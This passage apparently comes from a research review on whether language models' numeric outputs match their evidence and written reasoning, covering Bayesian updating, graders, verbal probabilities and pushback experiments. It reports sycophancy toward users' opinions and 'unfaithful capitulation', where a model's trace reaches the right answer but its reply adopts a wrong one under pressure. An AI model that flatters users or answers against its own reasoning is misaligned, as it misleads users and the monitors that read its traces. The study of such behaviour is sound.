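Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used patient records to test how a model responds to new evidence of controlled strength and direction. They asked Qwen3-8B for the probability that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the patient's earlier condition and the model's earlier estimate fixed, then supplied made-up new measurements that were worse or better by matched amounts. At the strongest level, breathing rate changed by 14 breaths per minute,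 oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and supplemental oxygen flow by 4 litres per minute. They ran these tests on 4,545 pairs of consecutive patient assessments, with random sampling turned off.

| Strength of evidence | Rise after worsening (points) | Fall after improvement (points) | Difference (points) | Difference adjusted for room to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.43 | 11.66 | 4.78 | −0.030 |
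| Moderate | 30.86 | 18.72 | 12.14 | 0.061 |
| Strong | 45.21 | 25.55 | 19.65 | 0.158 |

The estimate nearly always moved in the right direction, and it moved further when the evidence was stronger. It also moved further after bad news than after good news, partly because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each rise by the distance to 100% and each fall by the distance to zero. From 30%, for example, a rise of 35 points and a fall of 15 points each use half the available room, so the adjusted difference is zero.

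Under Bayes' rule, equally strong evidence for and against a claim can move an estimate by different amounts, on both the raw and adjusted measures. From 20%, evidence that quadruples the odds raises the estimate by 30 points, to 50%, while evidence that divides them by four lowers it by 14 points, to 6%. A model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would therefore show a raw difference of 16 points. Its adjusted difference would be about −0.33, because the fall covers 71% of the distance to 0%, while the rise covers only 38% of the distance to 100%. For any starting estimate below 50%, evidence of equal strength in each direction should produce a negative adjusted difference.

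This makes one of Zeng and Zhang's breakdowns more informative than the overall averages. They divided the strong-evidence cases into four groups by the earlier risk estimate, and the group with the lowest estimates had the largest adjusted difference, at 0.324. If those estimates were below 50%, a balanced updater would have produced a negative difference. The model seems to give more weight to bad news, if the matched measurements were equally informative. They may not have been, because the researchers kept all values within physiological limits, and a patient whose oxygen saturation is already 97% cannot improve by 7 points.

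In another test, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current measurements the same and changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by 26 points on average. The current measurements already covered the previous 24 hours, so the earlier estimate should have added little. If the model described the measurements the same way each time, it would give identical reasons for estimates that differed by an average of 26 points.

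Zeng and Zhang had the data to test this. Each time the model revisited an earlier estimate, it listed evidence for and against deterioration and labelled its decision "KEEP" or "REVISE". A program could count the replies labelled "KEEP" in which the risk estimate changed a lot, or those that listed mainly favourable evidence but raised the estimate. Zeng and Zhang report no such comparison. They compared the estimates with the measurements and with patient outcomes.

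Responding to evidence also didn't make the estimates accurate. On the real patient histories, the model ranked patients by risk barely better than chance, scoring 0.545 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Showing the model its previous assessment made its error larger in 46% of cases and smaller in 30%. The researchers then tried accepting the change only when the measurements clearly pointed in the same direction. Of the accepted changes that affected accuracy, 47% made it worse, compared with 60% without this filter. But the filter accepted a change in fewer than 6% of cases.

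### Checking a model against its own probabilities

A researcher who doesn't know the true likelihood ratio can ask the model to estimate its two parts, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and the probability of the evidence if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior that the model should give, based on its own estimates.

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. They gave seven models a random part of each patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. The models often refused to state a probability, so the researchers calculated one from the probabilities of the answer tokens "T" and "F". The results therefore describe probabilities inside the model, not a number that a user would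 read.

According to the paper's abstract, the models' posteriors differed from the calculated ones by up to 30% on average. The body uses squared differences, which give more weight to large errors, and converts them to gaps of about 24% for Llama 3.1 8B and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Such a gap can't show which of the model's estimates is wrong. A model might update its diagnosis sensibly but be bad at judging how common a particular glucose reading is among people with diabetes. In this case, though, the error seems to be mostly in the final estimate. For every model except GPT-4o, the posterior calculated by Bayes' rule predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own final estimate. Even the model's first estimate, which used fewer measurements, predicted it better than the final one.

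The study also compared the models' forecasts with their bets. The models gave probabilities for 366 Metaculus questions, then saw a market price and were asked to bet. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the market price implies 45%. In every setting, each model bet on the side favoured by its forecast at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their forecasts in a majority of cases.

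Noise could explain some of this, because a forecast near the market price can fall on either side of it by chance. The betting prompt also told the model to form its own estimate first, so the bet may rest on a new forecast. But chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because the direction of each model's bets was strongly correlated (85–90%) between two versions of the task with different goals. Pal and colleagues compared one output with another and did not examine the written reasons for either.

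### When the evidence is someone's opinion

If a user says that the council will approve the tram line and the model raises its forecast, the change could be flattery or a reasonable response to someone who may know the town. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish the two by attributing the same opinion to different people. The model first estimated a probability from neutral evidence. It estimated again after reading that a named third person believed the outcome would occur, and again with "I believe" in place of the name. The researchers treated any movement beyond the shift for the third person as sycophancy.

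The effect of changing the speaker from the third person to the user was measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so that equal steps represent evidence of equal strength. The change added 0.624 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.075 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These shifts would raise a 60% forecast to about 74% for Llama and about 62% for the other two. Giving the user's evidence more weight might be rational if the user were better informed than a stranger, but nothing in the prompt indicated that.

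Atwell and colleagues also used the models' own likelihoods to calculate a Bayesian posterior. With no user opinion in the prompt, the models' estimates typically missed it by 20 to 45 points. When the user's opinion raised an estimate that was already too high, the error grew, but when the estimate was too low, the same push brought it closer to the posterior in every model they tested before retraining. Agreement with a Bayesian norm is therefore weak evidence that a model weighed the evidence well, because two errors can cancel out. As in the diabetes study, the researchers compared only the numbers with a norm, not the written reasons.

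Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied outside evidence that proposes an answer, such as the output of a calculator. They describe the result as

log(new odds) = w × log(old odds) + strength of the evidence,

where w is the weight that the model gives to its original view. Bayes' rule requires w = 1. On arithmetic problems, they measured values between 0.20 and 0.65.

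A low w has little effect on the tram forecast because 60% is close to even odds. With w = 0.4, evidence that doubles the odds would produce 70% instead of 75%. The error is much larger for an unlikely event. Starting from 10%, the correct update is to 18%, but a model with w = 0.4 would move to 45%. The same low w can therefore look like a slight underreaction in one forecast and a large overreaction in another.

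Kawada and Kellis compared the models' judgements with their answers, though in separate trials and without examining a full rationale. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

### When the calculation is on the page

Coin tosses are the clearest case of a number that follows from the written reasoning. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much new evidence it takes to change a model's estimate. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but one more head should move the first estimate much further than the second. The paper's formula, which assumes that every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, raises the first estimate to 60% and the second to 51%.

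The researchers gave nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 tosses, either as a list or as a summary of the counts. They then added 16 new tosses and calculated how many observations the models seemed to treat the old evidence as equal to. A Bayesian would treat it as 64 in either format. When the models answered without writing out any reasoning, the figure ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

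Suppose the first 64 tosses are half heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are heads. Pooling all 80 tosses gives 44 heads, or 55%. A model that treats the first 64 tosses as worth 9 would answer 66%, and one that treats them as worth 151 would answer 52%.

When three of the models reasoned before answering, they gave the old evidence the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in both formats. In their traces, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and took the estimate from the total. The estimate followed this total even when the model had miscounted. If a model counted 48 heads instead of 44, the matching answer would be 60%, which is wrong but consistent with the written work.

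Here the researchers did compare the reasoning with the number, and the two agreed. The answers repeated the miscounts, which suggests that the models were using the written total, since a separate calculation would probably not contain the same mistake. This isn't conclusive, because a single internal miscount could have produced both the text and the answer.

The result may not extend to the tram forecast. Coin tosses can be counted and added, so the trace can contain the whole calculation. A committee's endorsement has no obvious numerical weight, and a model can discuss it for several paragraphs without establishing whether the forecast should be 65% or 75%.

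### Panels that revise after feedback

Most of these studies presented new facts or opinions to a single model. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) instead simulated a panel of experts, imitating the Delphi technique, in which human experts give estimates anonymously and reconsider them after feedback. One model played five experts with different backgrounds, each of whom wrote a risk estimate and a rationale. A model acting as mediator then summarised the numbers and the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the experts answered again.

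The feedback mixes evidence with social pressure. An argument that an expert had overlooked is a good reason to revise, but an expert can also drift towards the average of the other estimates. Suppose five experts begin at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%, and each moves halfway to the average without learning anything new. Their estimates become 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70%, which halves the spread and leaves the average at 60%. The five experts also come from the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. To tell whether an argument caused a revision, a researcher would have to compare each expert's first and second rationales with the change in its number.

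The paper's main accuracy results don't test the effect of feedback, because each panel answered only once. In those results, the panels estimated how well AI agents would perform on cybersecurity tests, and for the two leading models the estimates correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates. Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts, and the models agreed with the human panels on most quantities.

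They read the rationales for signs that the models had used the evidence, but did not score whether each rationale supported its number. When the prompt hid the names of the AI agents and tests, the models extrapolated from patterns in the figures. When it included the agents' names, the models discussed how capable the agents were. The estimates also became more accurate, so the numbers changed along with the reasoning.

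In a study of ransomware attacks, the model panels' estimates differed systematically from those of the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz read the rationales and reasoning traces and found that the question was ambiguous about which conditions the estimate should assume. After they clarified the wording and ran the panel again, the estimates were consistent. If they had compared only the numbers, they would have attributed the difference to an error in the models' judgement.

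## Turning a verbal judgement into a number

Unlike a tally of coin tosses, most rationales don't imply an exact number. If a model calls approval of the tram line "fairly likely", 65%, 70% and 75% all fit the phrase. Similarly, a grader that finds "a serious flaw" in an essay could give it 5/10 or 6/10. A model's reasons can therefore be sound and its opinion stable while its number still surprises a reader who uses the scale differently. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that critiques agree with ratings less often than with true-or-false verdicts.

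### What "likely" and "possible" mean as percentages

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, ranging from "impossible" to "certain". They sent each prompt ten times and compared the averages with a review of 20 studies of how people read such words.

On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average combines people who take "possible" to mean close to 0 with others who take it to mean close to 50. Most models also placed "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people did. A person who reads "approval is possible" beside 50% may think the number is too high, even though the model is using the word as it usually does.

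The choice between a word and its opposite also affects the number. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. If "approval is likely" means a 70% chance to a reader, then "rejection is unlikely" means a 15% chance of rejection, which implies an 85% chance of approval. The models' averages add up to about 96%, so the same change of wording moves the implied forecast by only about 4 points.

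Petridis and colleagues also asked for a short reason with each number. Most models' answers then varied less from run to run, but the models differed more from one another. The required output lists the number before the reason, so the written reason can't have made the number more consistent. The effect must come from the request itself or from reasoning outside the reply.

Asking for a reason also introduced new errors. GPT-5.4-nano rated "impossible" near 0% in some runs, at 50% in others and at 90% in at least one. In one reply about "almost certain", gpt-oss-20b gave a probability of 1%, and the stated reason was that the prompt's exact text, with its nested quotation marks, would almost never occur naturally. The reason fits the number, but both concern how likely the prompt's text is to occur instead of the probability that "almost certain" conveys.

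Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the opposite step, from numbers to words. They gave nine models simulated predictions of events such as floods and cancer diagnoses, and asked them to choose the best of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again. But their choices did not reliably follow the size of the numbers, so a model might call one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely".

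The researchers also tested the models with the exact likelihood in the prompt, so the models had no statistics to work out. The problem remained, and the researchers concluded that it came from how the models chose their words. Six of the nine models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the scoring also penalised models that left some phrases unused. Larger models may do better than the overall result suggests.

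### Graders that name an error and still give too many marks

*RealMath-Eval* uses marks instead of percentages. It contains 224 exam answers by high-school students, which experts scored under a detailed marking scheme. Four models scored the same answers. Depending on the model, they matched the expert's mark on 26% to 38% of the answers and missed it by two or more marks on 26% to 49%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two human marks matched 82% of the time and never differed by two or more.

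The paper describes four answers that Gemini 3 Pro scored far too generously:

| Student's answer | Expert's mark | Gemini's mark | What Gemini wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric function | 2/14 | 11/14 | Called a wrong substitution a "Major Error" |
| Sequence, second part blank | 1/14 | 7/14 | Accepted a fragment as a valid alternative method |
| Triangle | 9/14 | 14/14 | Noted missing algebra but treated it as implied |
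| Sequence, both parts attempted | 5/14 | 10/14 | Named an incomplete proof and a wrong sum |

In the first answer, the student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, when it equals sin 2*x*. Gemini found the mistake, then gave credit for later steps that followed from the wrong function. The expert treated the mistake as invalidating those steps, and the two scores differed by nine marks. In the last answer, Gemini took off one mark for the incomplete proof and three for the wrong sum. That left 6/7 and 4/7, a total of 10/14, which is five marks too many.

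These replies are not clear mismatches. The words "Major Error" alone would suggest a low mark, but someone who read the whole rationale, including the credit for later steps, could well arrive at 11. The number fits the rationale, which is based on a more lenient marking policy than the expert's. An auditor model that compared only the number and the rationale would probably find nothing wrong, because the fault is visible only when they are checked against the marking scheme.

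The researchers selected the four cases as examples, so the cases don't show how often a model identifies an error but deducts too few marks for it. The researchers also classified all 64 answers on which Gemini was off by two marks or more. In 41% of them, the disagreement was about how severely to penalise an error. The rest involved missing steps or gaps in the logic.

The prompt may have encouraged some of this leniency, since it tells the model to value understanding over formatting and to credit correct reasoning even when it is poorly presented. When the prompt told Gemini to verify each step before scoring, the share of its scores that were off by two marks or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Adding two marked examples from the same problem lowered it only to 26.0%. We would expect this if the model already finds many of the errors but has trouble deciding how many marks to deduct for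 them.

Softening can also occur between a rating and its written rationale. In *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rate recordings of English learners on five levels, from "Worst" to "Excellent", and to add a rationale. A second model classified the tone of 1,941 rationales as positive, neutral or negative.

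The tone of the rationales matched the model's own rating 88% to 91% of the time, depending on the rating. Every mismatch was off by one step. For example, 12% of the rationales for negative ratings were neutral in tone, and none were positive.

The same rationales were much less negative than human ratings. When people rated a recording negatively, 47% of the model's rationales were neutral and 8% were positive. Since the rationales mostly agreed with the model's own ratings, most of this difference must already have been in those ratings. However, the three categories (negative, neutral and positive) are coarse, so a rationale that suits "Excellent" would probably count as matching a rating of "Good".

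### The probabilities behind a written score

Before a model writes a mark out of ten, it assigns a probability to each possible mark, but the reader sees only one of them. A *probability-weighted score* uses them all:

S = Σ n × p(n),

where p(n) is the probability of mark n. The table shows three made-up sets of probabilities for the same essay.

| | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most probable mark | Weighted score |
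|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 10% | 40% | 30% | 15% | 6 | 6.40 |
| After a serious criticism | 25% | 30% | 40% | 5% | 0% | 6 | 5.25 |
| After a trivial rewording | 5% | 10% | 34% | 36% | 15% | 7 | 6.46 |

Suppose the model always writes its most probable mark. The serious criticism lowers the weighted score by more than a mark, but the model still writes 6, even though its new rationale might describe a much weaker essay. The written mark rises to 7 after the trivial rewording, which hardly moves the weighted score, so the model may have no new reason to give for the change.

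If the model samples at random instead, the first set of probabilities gives a mark other than 6 in 60% of runs. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate each of a large set of responses ten times. Even the steadiest models gave their most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and others only 40% to 50%. If a single 6/10 appears beside a rationale that suits 7/10, the model may have sampled a mark it gives less often.

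Girrbach and colleagues also found that ratings bunch near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to express differences. They compared ratings for pairs of responses to the same prompt, where GPT-4 had preferred one of the two. Llama 70B gave both responses the same rating in about 43% of pairs on a five-point scale and about 27% on a ten-point scale. Two critiques can therefore describe work of different quality and still end in the same number.

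*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to information lost in whole-number scoring, since a model can assign different probabilities to the possible scores and still give the same score. Models scored responses one at a time and also chose the better of two. When Llama-3.1-70B used a five-point scale, its scores conflicted with its choices in 23.32% of pairs. Probability-weighted scores based on a 100-point scale reduced this to 14.89%.

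Some of that improvement is automatic, because Wang and colleagues count tied scores as a conflict whenever the direct comparison picks a winner, and weighted scores rarely tie. But rounding alone can't explain the remaining conflicts, so the model must sometimes judge responses differently when it sees them side by side.

The score a model writes may not be the one it gave the highest probability, even when the model makes no random choices. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two scores in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models rated general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs" on seven questions, including how accurate each statement was and how common the property was. The written score was the most probable one for 58% to 99% of items, depending on the model and question.

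One technical reason is that a model may write a number in pieces. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, a model gives 70 a probability of 30%, 85 a probability of 25% and 80 a probability of 20%, with the rest spread over numbers that start with other digits. The most probable number is 70. But if the model writes one digit at a time and picks the most probable digit each time, it starts with "8", which has a probability of 45% compared with 30% for "7", and then writes "5", giving 85.

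Because of such effects, Abassy and colleagues treat the disagreement as an upper limit on how far the written rating departs from the model's own judgement. The written ratings still tracked the weighted ones fairly well, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. An auditor who can read the probabilities should compare the rationale with both the written and the weighted score. For the many commercial models that don't expose these probabilities, averaging several runs is the nearest substitute.

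### Asking for the number in another way

The form of the request can change the answer too. In a May 2026 experiment, a researcher made 25,920 calls to four models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) to compare how they choose between gambles with how they price them. The main test used 28 pairs of gambles, one offering a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large one. A pair might offer an 80% chance of $10 or a 25% chance of $32, both worth $8 on average. In separate calls, the model either chose between the two gambles or named a selling price for one of them.

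The models often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same reversal in people in the 1970s.

Random variation would produce some disagreement by itself, so the researcher calculated how much it could explain. Let c be the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and v the share of price comparisons in which it values that gamble more highly. If the researcher pairs choices and prices at random, they disagree at a rate of

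c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

With c = 0.80 and v = 0.35, this gives a disagreement rate of 59%. However the researcher paired the answers, at least |c − v|, or 45%, of the pairs would disagree. If c and v were both 0.5, the rate would be 50% but the minimum would be zero, so noise could explain all of the disagreement.

At the models' lowest reasoning settings, choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time, including a minimum of 34.2% that noise could not explain. At the highest settings, they disagreed 30.7% of the time, and the minimum was 27.1%. More reasoning therefore removed most of the disagreement that noise could explain, but left most of the rest.

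The minimum is somewhat uncertain because each estimate rests on only ten runs. The direction of the disagreement is further evidence that it is systematic, since noise alone would favour neither direction. At the lowest settings, models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the reverse in only 9.5%.

The experiment compared choices with prices and did not test written reasons. One possible explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the size of the prize. If so, a rationale written for the choice could describe that choice accurately and still be a poor guide to the price.

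Earlier models showed a similar problem with confidence. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) asked GPT-4-turbo how confident it was in its answers to questions about causes. It gave at least 95 out of 100 for 78% of them, but when asked for fair betting odds on the same questions, it never offered better than even odds. The models they tested seemed to interpret "odds" in different ways, so the low odds may reflect confusion about the scale more than real doubt.

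### How wide a tolerance a fair test needs

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that use hand-written rules or a second model to convert phrases into numbers. For example, they might turn "I am not very sure" into 0.3. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its values from a review of how people read 35 common expressions. Such lists leave out most of the ways people hedge. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found an existing set of 18 expressions too narrow and trained a model to score whole sentences instead.

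Giving each phrase a single value makes the test too strict. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents each phrase as a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. If readings of "likely" followed such a curve with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, nine out of ten of them would fall between about 52% and 85%.

Petridis and colleagues measured how consistently models translate between numbers and words. They gave each model a number, asked for a phrase that described it, and then asked in a separate call what number that phrase represented. The average error ranged from 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25.

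These averages give a rough guide to the tolerance. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average of 4.5 points means 95% of them are within about 11 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, whose average error was 15 points, the same calculation gives about 37 points. These ranges may be too wide, because they include two translations and a rationale with a number involves only one. They also leave out differences between the model and its reader, such as the 14-point gap on "possible".

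For the strongest models, a tolerance of 10 to 15 points either side of the expected value therefore seems fair for most phrases, with more for "possible". For the weakest, a fair tolerance would cover so much of the scale that the test would detect very little. When marks follow a detailed marking scheme, one mark either way should be enough, since the two human markers in *RealMath-Eval* never differed by two. For verbal ratings such as "Good" and "Excellent", a difference of one step is weak evidence of a fault. All these ranges should be wider if the auditor has only one run, because they don't allow for random variation between runs.

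Revised forecasts are harder to test because their rationales often use comparisons, such as "more likely". Petridis and colleagues did not test these comparisons, and they note that "more likely" could describe a move from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%. Checking the direction of the change doesn't require turning words into a number, so an auditor should check it separately and allow no margin of error.

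In the tram example, suppose the auditor takes "slightly more likely" than 60% to mean about 65%, and allows 12 points on either side. A test of distance alone would accept anything from 53% to 77%, including 55%, which contradicts "more likely". With the direction check added, the number must be above 60% and no higher than 77%, which rules out 55% and 85%. A tolerance of 37 points would remove the upper limit, so 85% would pass.

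## When the reasoning reaches one answer and the model gives another

A phrase like "slightly more likely" fits several numbers, so a checker has to allow some tolerance. Other reasoning includes an exact number, which needs no interpretation. If the trace for the tram forecast ends with "so I will say 70%" and the reply gives 60%, the mismatch is a hand-off failure.

This failure can mislead anyone who sees only part of the output. After a user challenges an answer, someone who reads only the trace might think the model kept it, while someone who reads only the reply would think the model gave in.

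### Nine rounds of pushback

Li and colleagues looked for hand-off failures in nine-round conversations where a user keeps challenging the model without offering evidence. The model answers a question in the first round. In each of the next eight, the user makes a different challenge, such as "Most people disagree with this" or "As an expert, I am confident you are wrong", and then repeats the question. Two of the challenges name a wrong answer. The challenges come in a random order for each question, and the model can see everything said so far.

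The researchers used three sets of 700 questions: four-option general-knowledge questions, exam-style questions from MMLU-Pro, most with ten options, and school word problems with numeric answers. Most of their evidence comes from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model whose reasoning trace they could switch on or off.

For every round, they recorded whether the answer was right and whether the trace had concluded the right answer. Another copy of Qwen3-32B judged the traces. It saw neither the question nor the correct answer, and returned the letter that the trace had settled on, or "N" if it found no clear conclusion. The two records give four combinations:

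| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace right | The model kept its answer for good reasons | Hand-off failure, which the paper calls "unfaithful capitulation" |
| Trace wrong | The answer was better than the reasoning | Reasoning and answer both failed |

A count of changed answers can't separate the two cells on the right, because the answer is wrong in both.

One question asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. The correct answer was C, between two folds at the back of the mouth, and D was "at all three sites". The model chose C, and the user asked, "Are you sure?" In its new trace, the model went through the options again and ended with "The answer is C", but it then gave D in its reply. It also described C in the trace as the user's initial answer, although the model had given it.

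### How often the trace was still right

The main statistic covers questions that the model answered correctly at first and then got wrong in a later round. For each question, Li and colleagues checked whether the trace from the first round with a wrong answer still ended with the correct answer.

| Questions | Reasoning | Model changed to a wrong answer | Trace still right at the first wrong answer |
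|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge, four options | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| General knowledge, no options | On | 25.4% | 55.1% |
| Word problems, numeric answers | On | 4.3% | 32.0% |

With reasoning on, the trace was still right in about half of the cases where the model had to choose an option. Removing the options made little difference, so answering with a letter doesn't explain the failure. The figure was lower for word problems, where 8 of 25 changed answers were hand-off failures, but that is a small sample.

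With reasoning off, the share of hand-off failures fell to between 13% and 15%. Li and colleagues take this drop as causal evidence that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. The model writes no separate trace in this setting, so the judge presumably read whatever working appeared in the reply.

The table supports a more modest conclusion. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough rate of hand-off failures per question. For the four-option general-knowledge set, that rate was 6.1% with reasoning on and 3.9% with it off. The other changed answers, where the reasoning was also wrong or unclear, fell from about 26% of questions to 6%, so the model gave in less often overall when it reasoned. Even if the rate of hand-off failures had stayed at 3.9%, their share of the changed answers would have risen to about 40%. Reasoning may have caused some extra hand-off failures, but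 most of the increase in their share came from the drop in other failures.

The exact share also depends on the set-up. The original experiment presented the challenges in a fixed order and used a different judge. There, the trace was still right in 69% of cases for the same 32-billion-parameter model, and the share was 14 to 67 percentage points higher with reasoning on than off across all five sizes of Qwen3.

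Two other models had only a few cases to study. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes its trace in a separate channel, had hand-off failures in 12 of 14 changed answers on general knowledge and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-4-31B-it, which reasoned inside its reply, had them in 4 of 21 and 2 of 9, respectively. Li and colleagues suggest that a separate reasoning channel makes the failure more likely. Their results fit that idea, but the two models differ in many other ways.

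### Whether the trace had settled on an answer

These figures depend on the judge reading each trace correctly. To check this, Li and colleagues gave 260 of the traces, including 100 hand-off failures, to GPT-4o with the same instructions. GPT-4o chose the same letter as the original judge in 86 of the failures, chose a different letter in one, and found no clear conclusion in 13. It found no clear conclusion in only one of the other 160 traces.

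The judges rarely contradicted each other, so the original judge was not simply inventing conclusions. But traces with hand-off failures were more ambiguous than the rest, and some may have ended before the model settled on an answer.

The two judges could also share an error, because both read at most 6,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 words. If longer traces were cut off at the end, neither judge could see a changed conclusion in the final paragraphs, and both would report the earlier one. Li and colleagues do not report how many traces exceeded the limit, but they note that the user's wrong suggestion tends to enter a trace late, where such a cut would hide it.

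### The probabilities after the trace

If the trace did reach the right answer, something after it must have produced the wrong letter. To investigate this, Li and colleagues took the conversation up to the end of the trace, added a short lead-in to an answer, and measured the probability the model assigned to each option letter as the next token. In 84% of hand-off failures, the right letter was the most probable, and its probability averaged 0.82. They conclude that the model had the right answer ready and that something overrode it.

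The paper describes this as a probe of 12,600 rounds, but its breakdown contains only 80 hand-off failures, so the 84% represents 67 cases.

More seriously, the probe may not have measured what happened in the conversation, because a model doesn't have to write its letter straight after the trace. Its reply may first restate the question or explain the choice, and every added word can change the probabilities for the letter. The tonsil reply has only a few words before the "D", at least as the paper prints it, but Li and colleagues do not report how much text came before the letter in the other cases. When they repeated the probe with four lead-ins, one of them generated by the model, the right letter remained the most probable in 84% to 91% of cases.

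Suppose a lead-in reproduced the real reply exactly. The only remaining step would be to choose a token from the probabilities. A program that always took the most probable token would write the right letter whenever that letter ranked first, but one that sampled according to the probabilities would sometimes write a wrong letter by chance. For example, if the right letter had a probability of 96% in each of 1,000 replies, about 40 replies would give a wrong one. A researcher who examined only those 40 would find that the right letter had been the most probable every time, even though only chance had kept it from being written.

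The 67 cases therefore reflect some mixture of chance and differences between the probe's text and the real reply. The opposite kind of disagreement suggests that the text matters. The probe also covered 197 rounds in which the trace reached a wrong answer but the model answered correctly. The correct letter was the most probable in only 1.5% of these rounds, and its average probability was 0.05. In both kinds of disagreement, the probe's most probable letter usually matched the trace's conclusion instead of the model's answer. The probe seems to measure the answer the model would give if it had to answer immediately after its trace, which is not always the answer it gives in a full reply.

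Li and colleagues found that the failures were most common after challenges that named an answer. They suggest that the model's attention to the named answer causes the override, but they did not measure attention. The user in the tonsil conversation only asked "Are you sure?", so the D in that reply can't have come from a suggestion.

### Rewriting the answer to match the trace

If the trace is right and the answer is wrong, an obvious repair is to make the answer match the trace. Whenever the judge's reading of the trace differed from the model's answer, Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match the letter in the trace.

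The repair did more harm than good. On the general-knowledge questions, it corrected a wrong answer in 13% of the cases where it acted and made a right answer wrong in 56%, and final accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 19% and 35%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Accuracy on the word problems hardly changed.

Li and colleagues attribute the repair's poor results to the traces. After several challenges, a trace contains both the right option and the one the user suggested, so the rewritten answer may pick up the wrong one. This could explain why the repair left many wrong answers uncorrected, but it doesn't explain well why the repair made right answers wrong. In a hand-off failure the model's answer is already wrong, so rewriting it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the paper's figures compare the same answer before and after the repair, at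 least 56% of the general-knowledge cases were not the hand-off failures the repair was meant to fix. In those cases the model had answered correctly, and either the trace was wrong or the judge had misread it.

The researchers can sort disagreements into the cells of their table because they have an answer key. The repair had to work without one, and so would a monitor. If a trace ends at 70% and the reply gives 60%, something went wrong, but the difference doesn't show which number is the better forecast. Running the question again would be safer than automatically replacing 60% with 70%.

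### True in the working, False in the answer

In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) found a similar failure without any revision prompt or pressure from a user. They gave five models logic problems in which every value is True or False. Each problem defines an operator with a table. One operator, for instance, returns True only if both inputs are False. The model then applies the operator several times, using each result as an input to the next step.

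On seven-step problems, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 31 of 450 incorrectly. In all 31, its written steps were correct and ended in True, but its final answer was False. It made 34 errors on a second set of 300 problems, and a program confirmed that each followed the same pattern. The same failure accounted for 17 of 19 errors on problems that mixed different operators.

The working was easy to read. When the researchers showed Claude the 31 failed replies in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced, it answered correctly every time. GPT-4o answered correctly for 30.

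Claude never made the opposite error of computing False and declaring True, although nearly half the problems had False as their answer. Random slips would have gone both ways. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more likely to declare False as uncertainty accumulates over a long chain. But with eight steps it made only 5 errors in 450 problems, fewer than we would expect if uncertainty built up steadily. They speculate that the model becomes more careful with longer chains.

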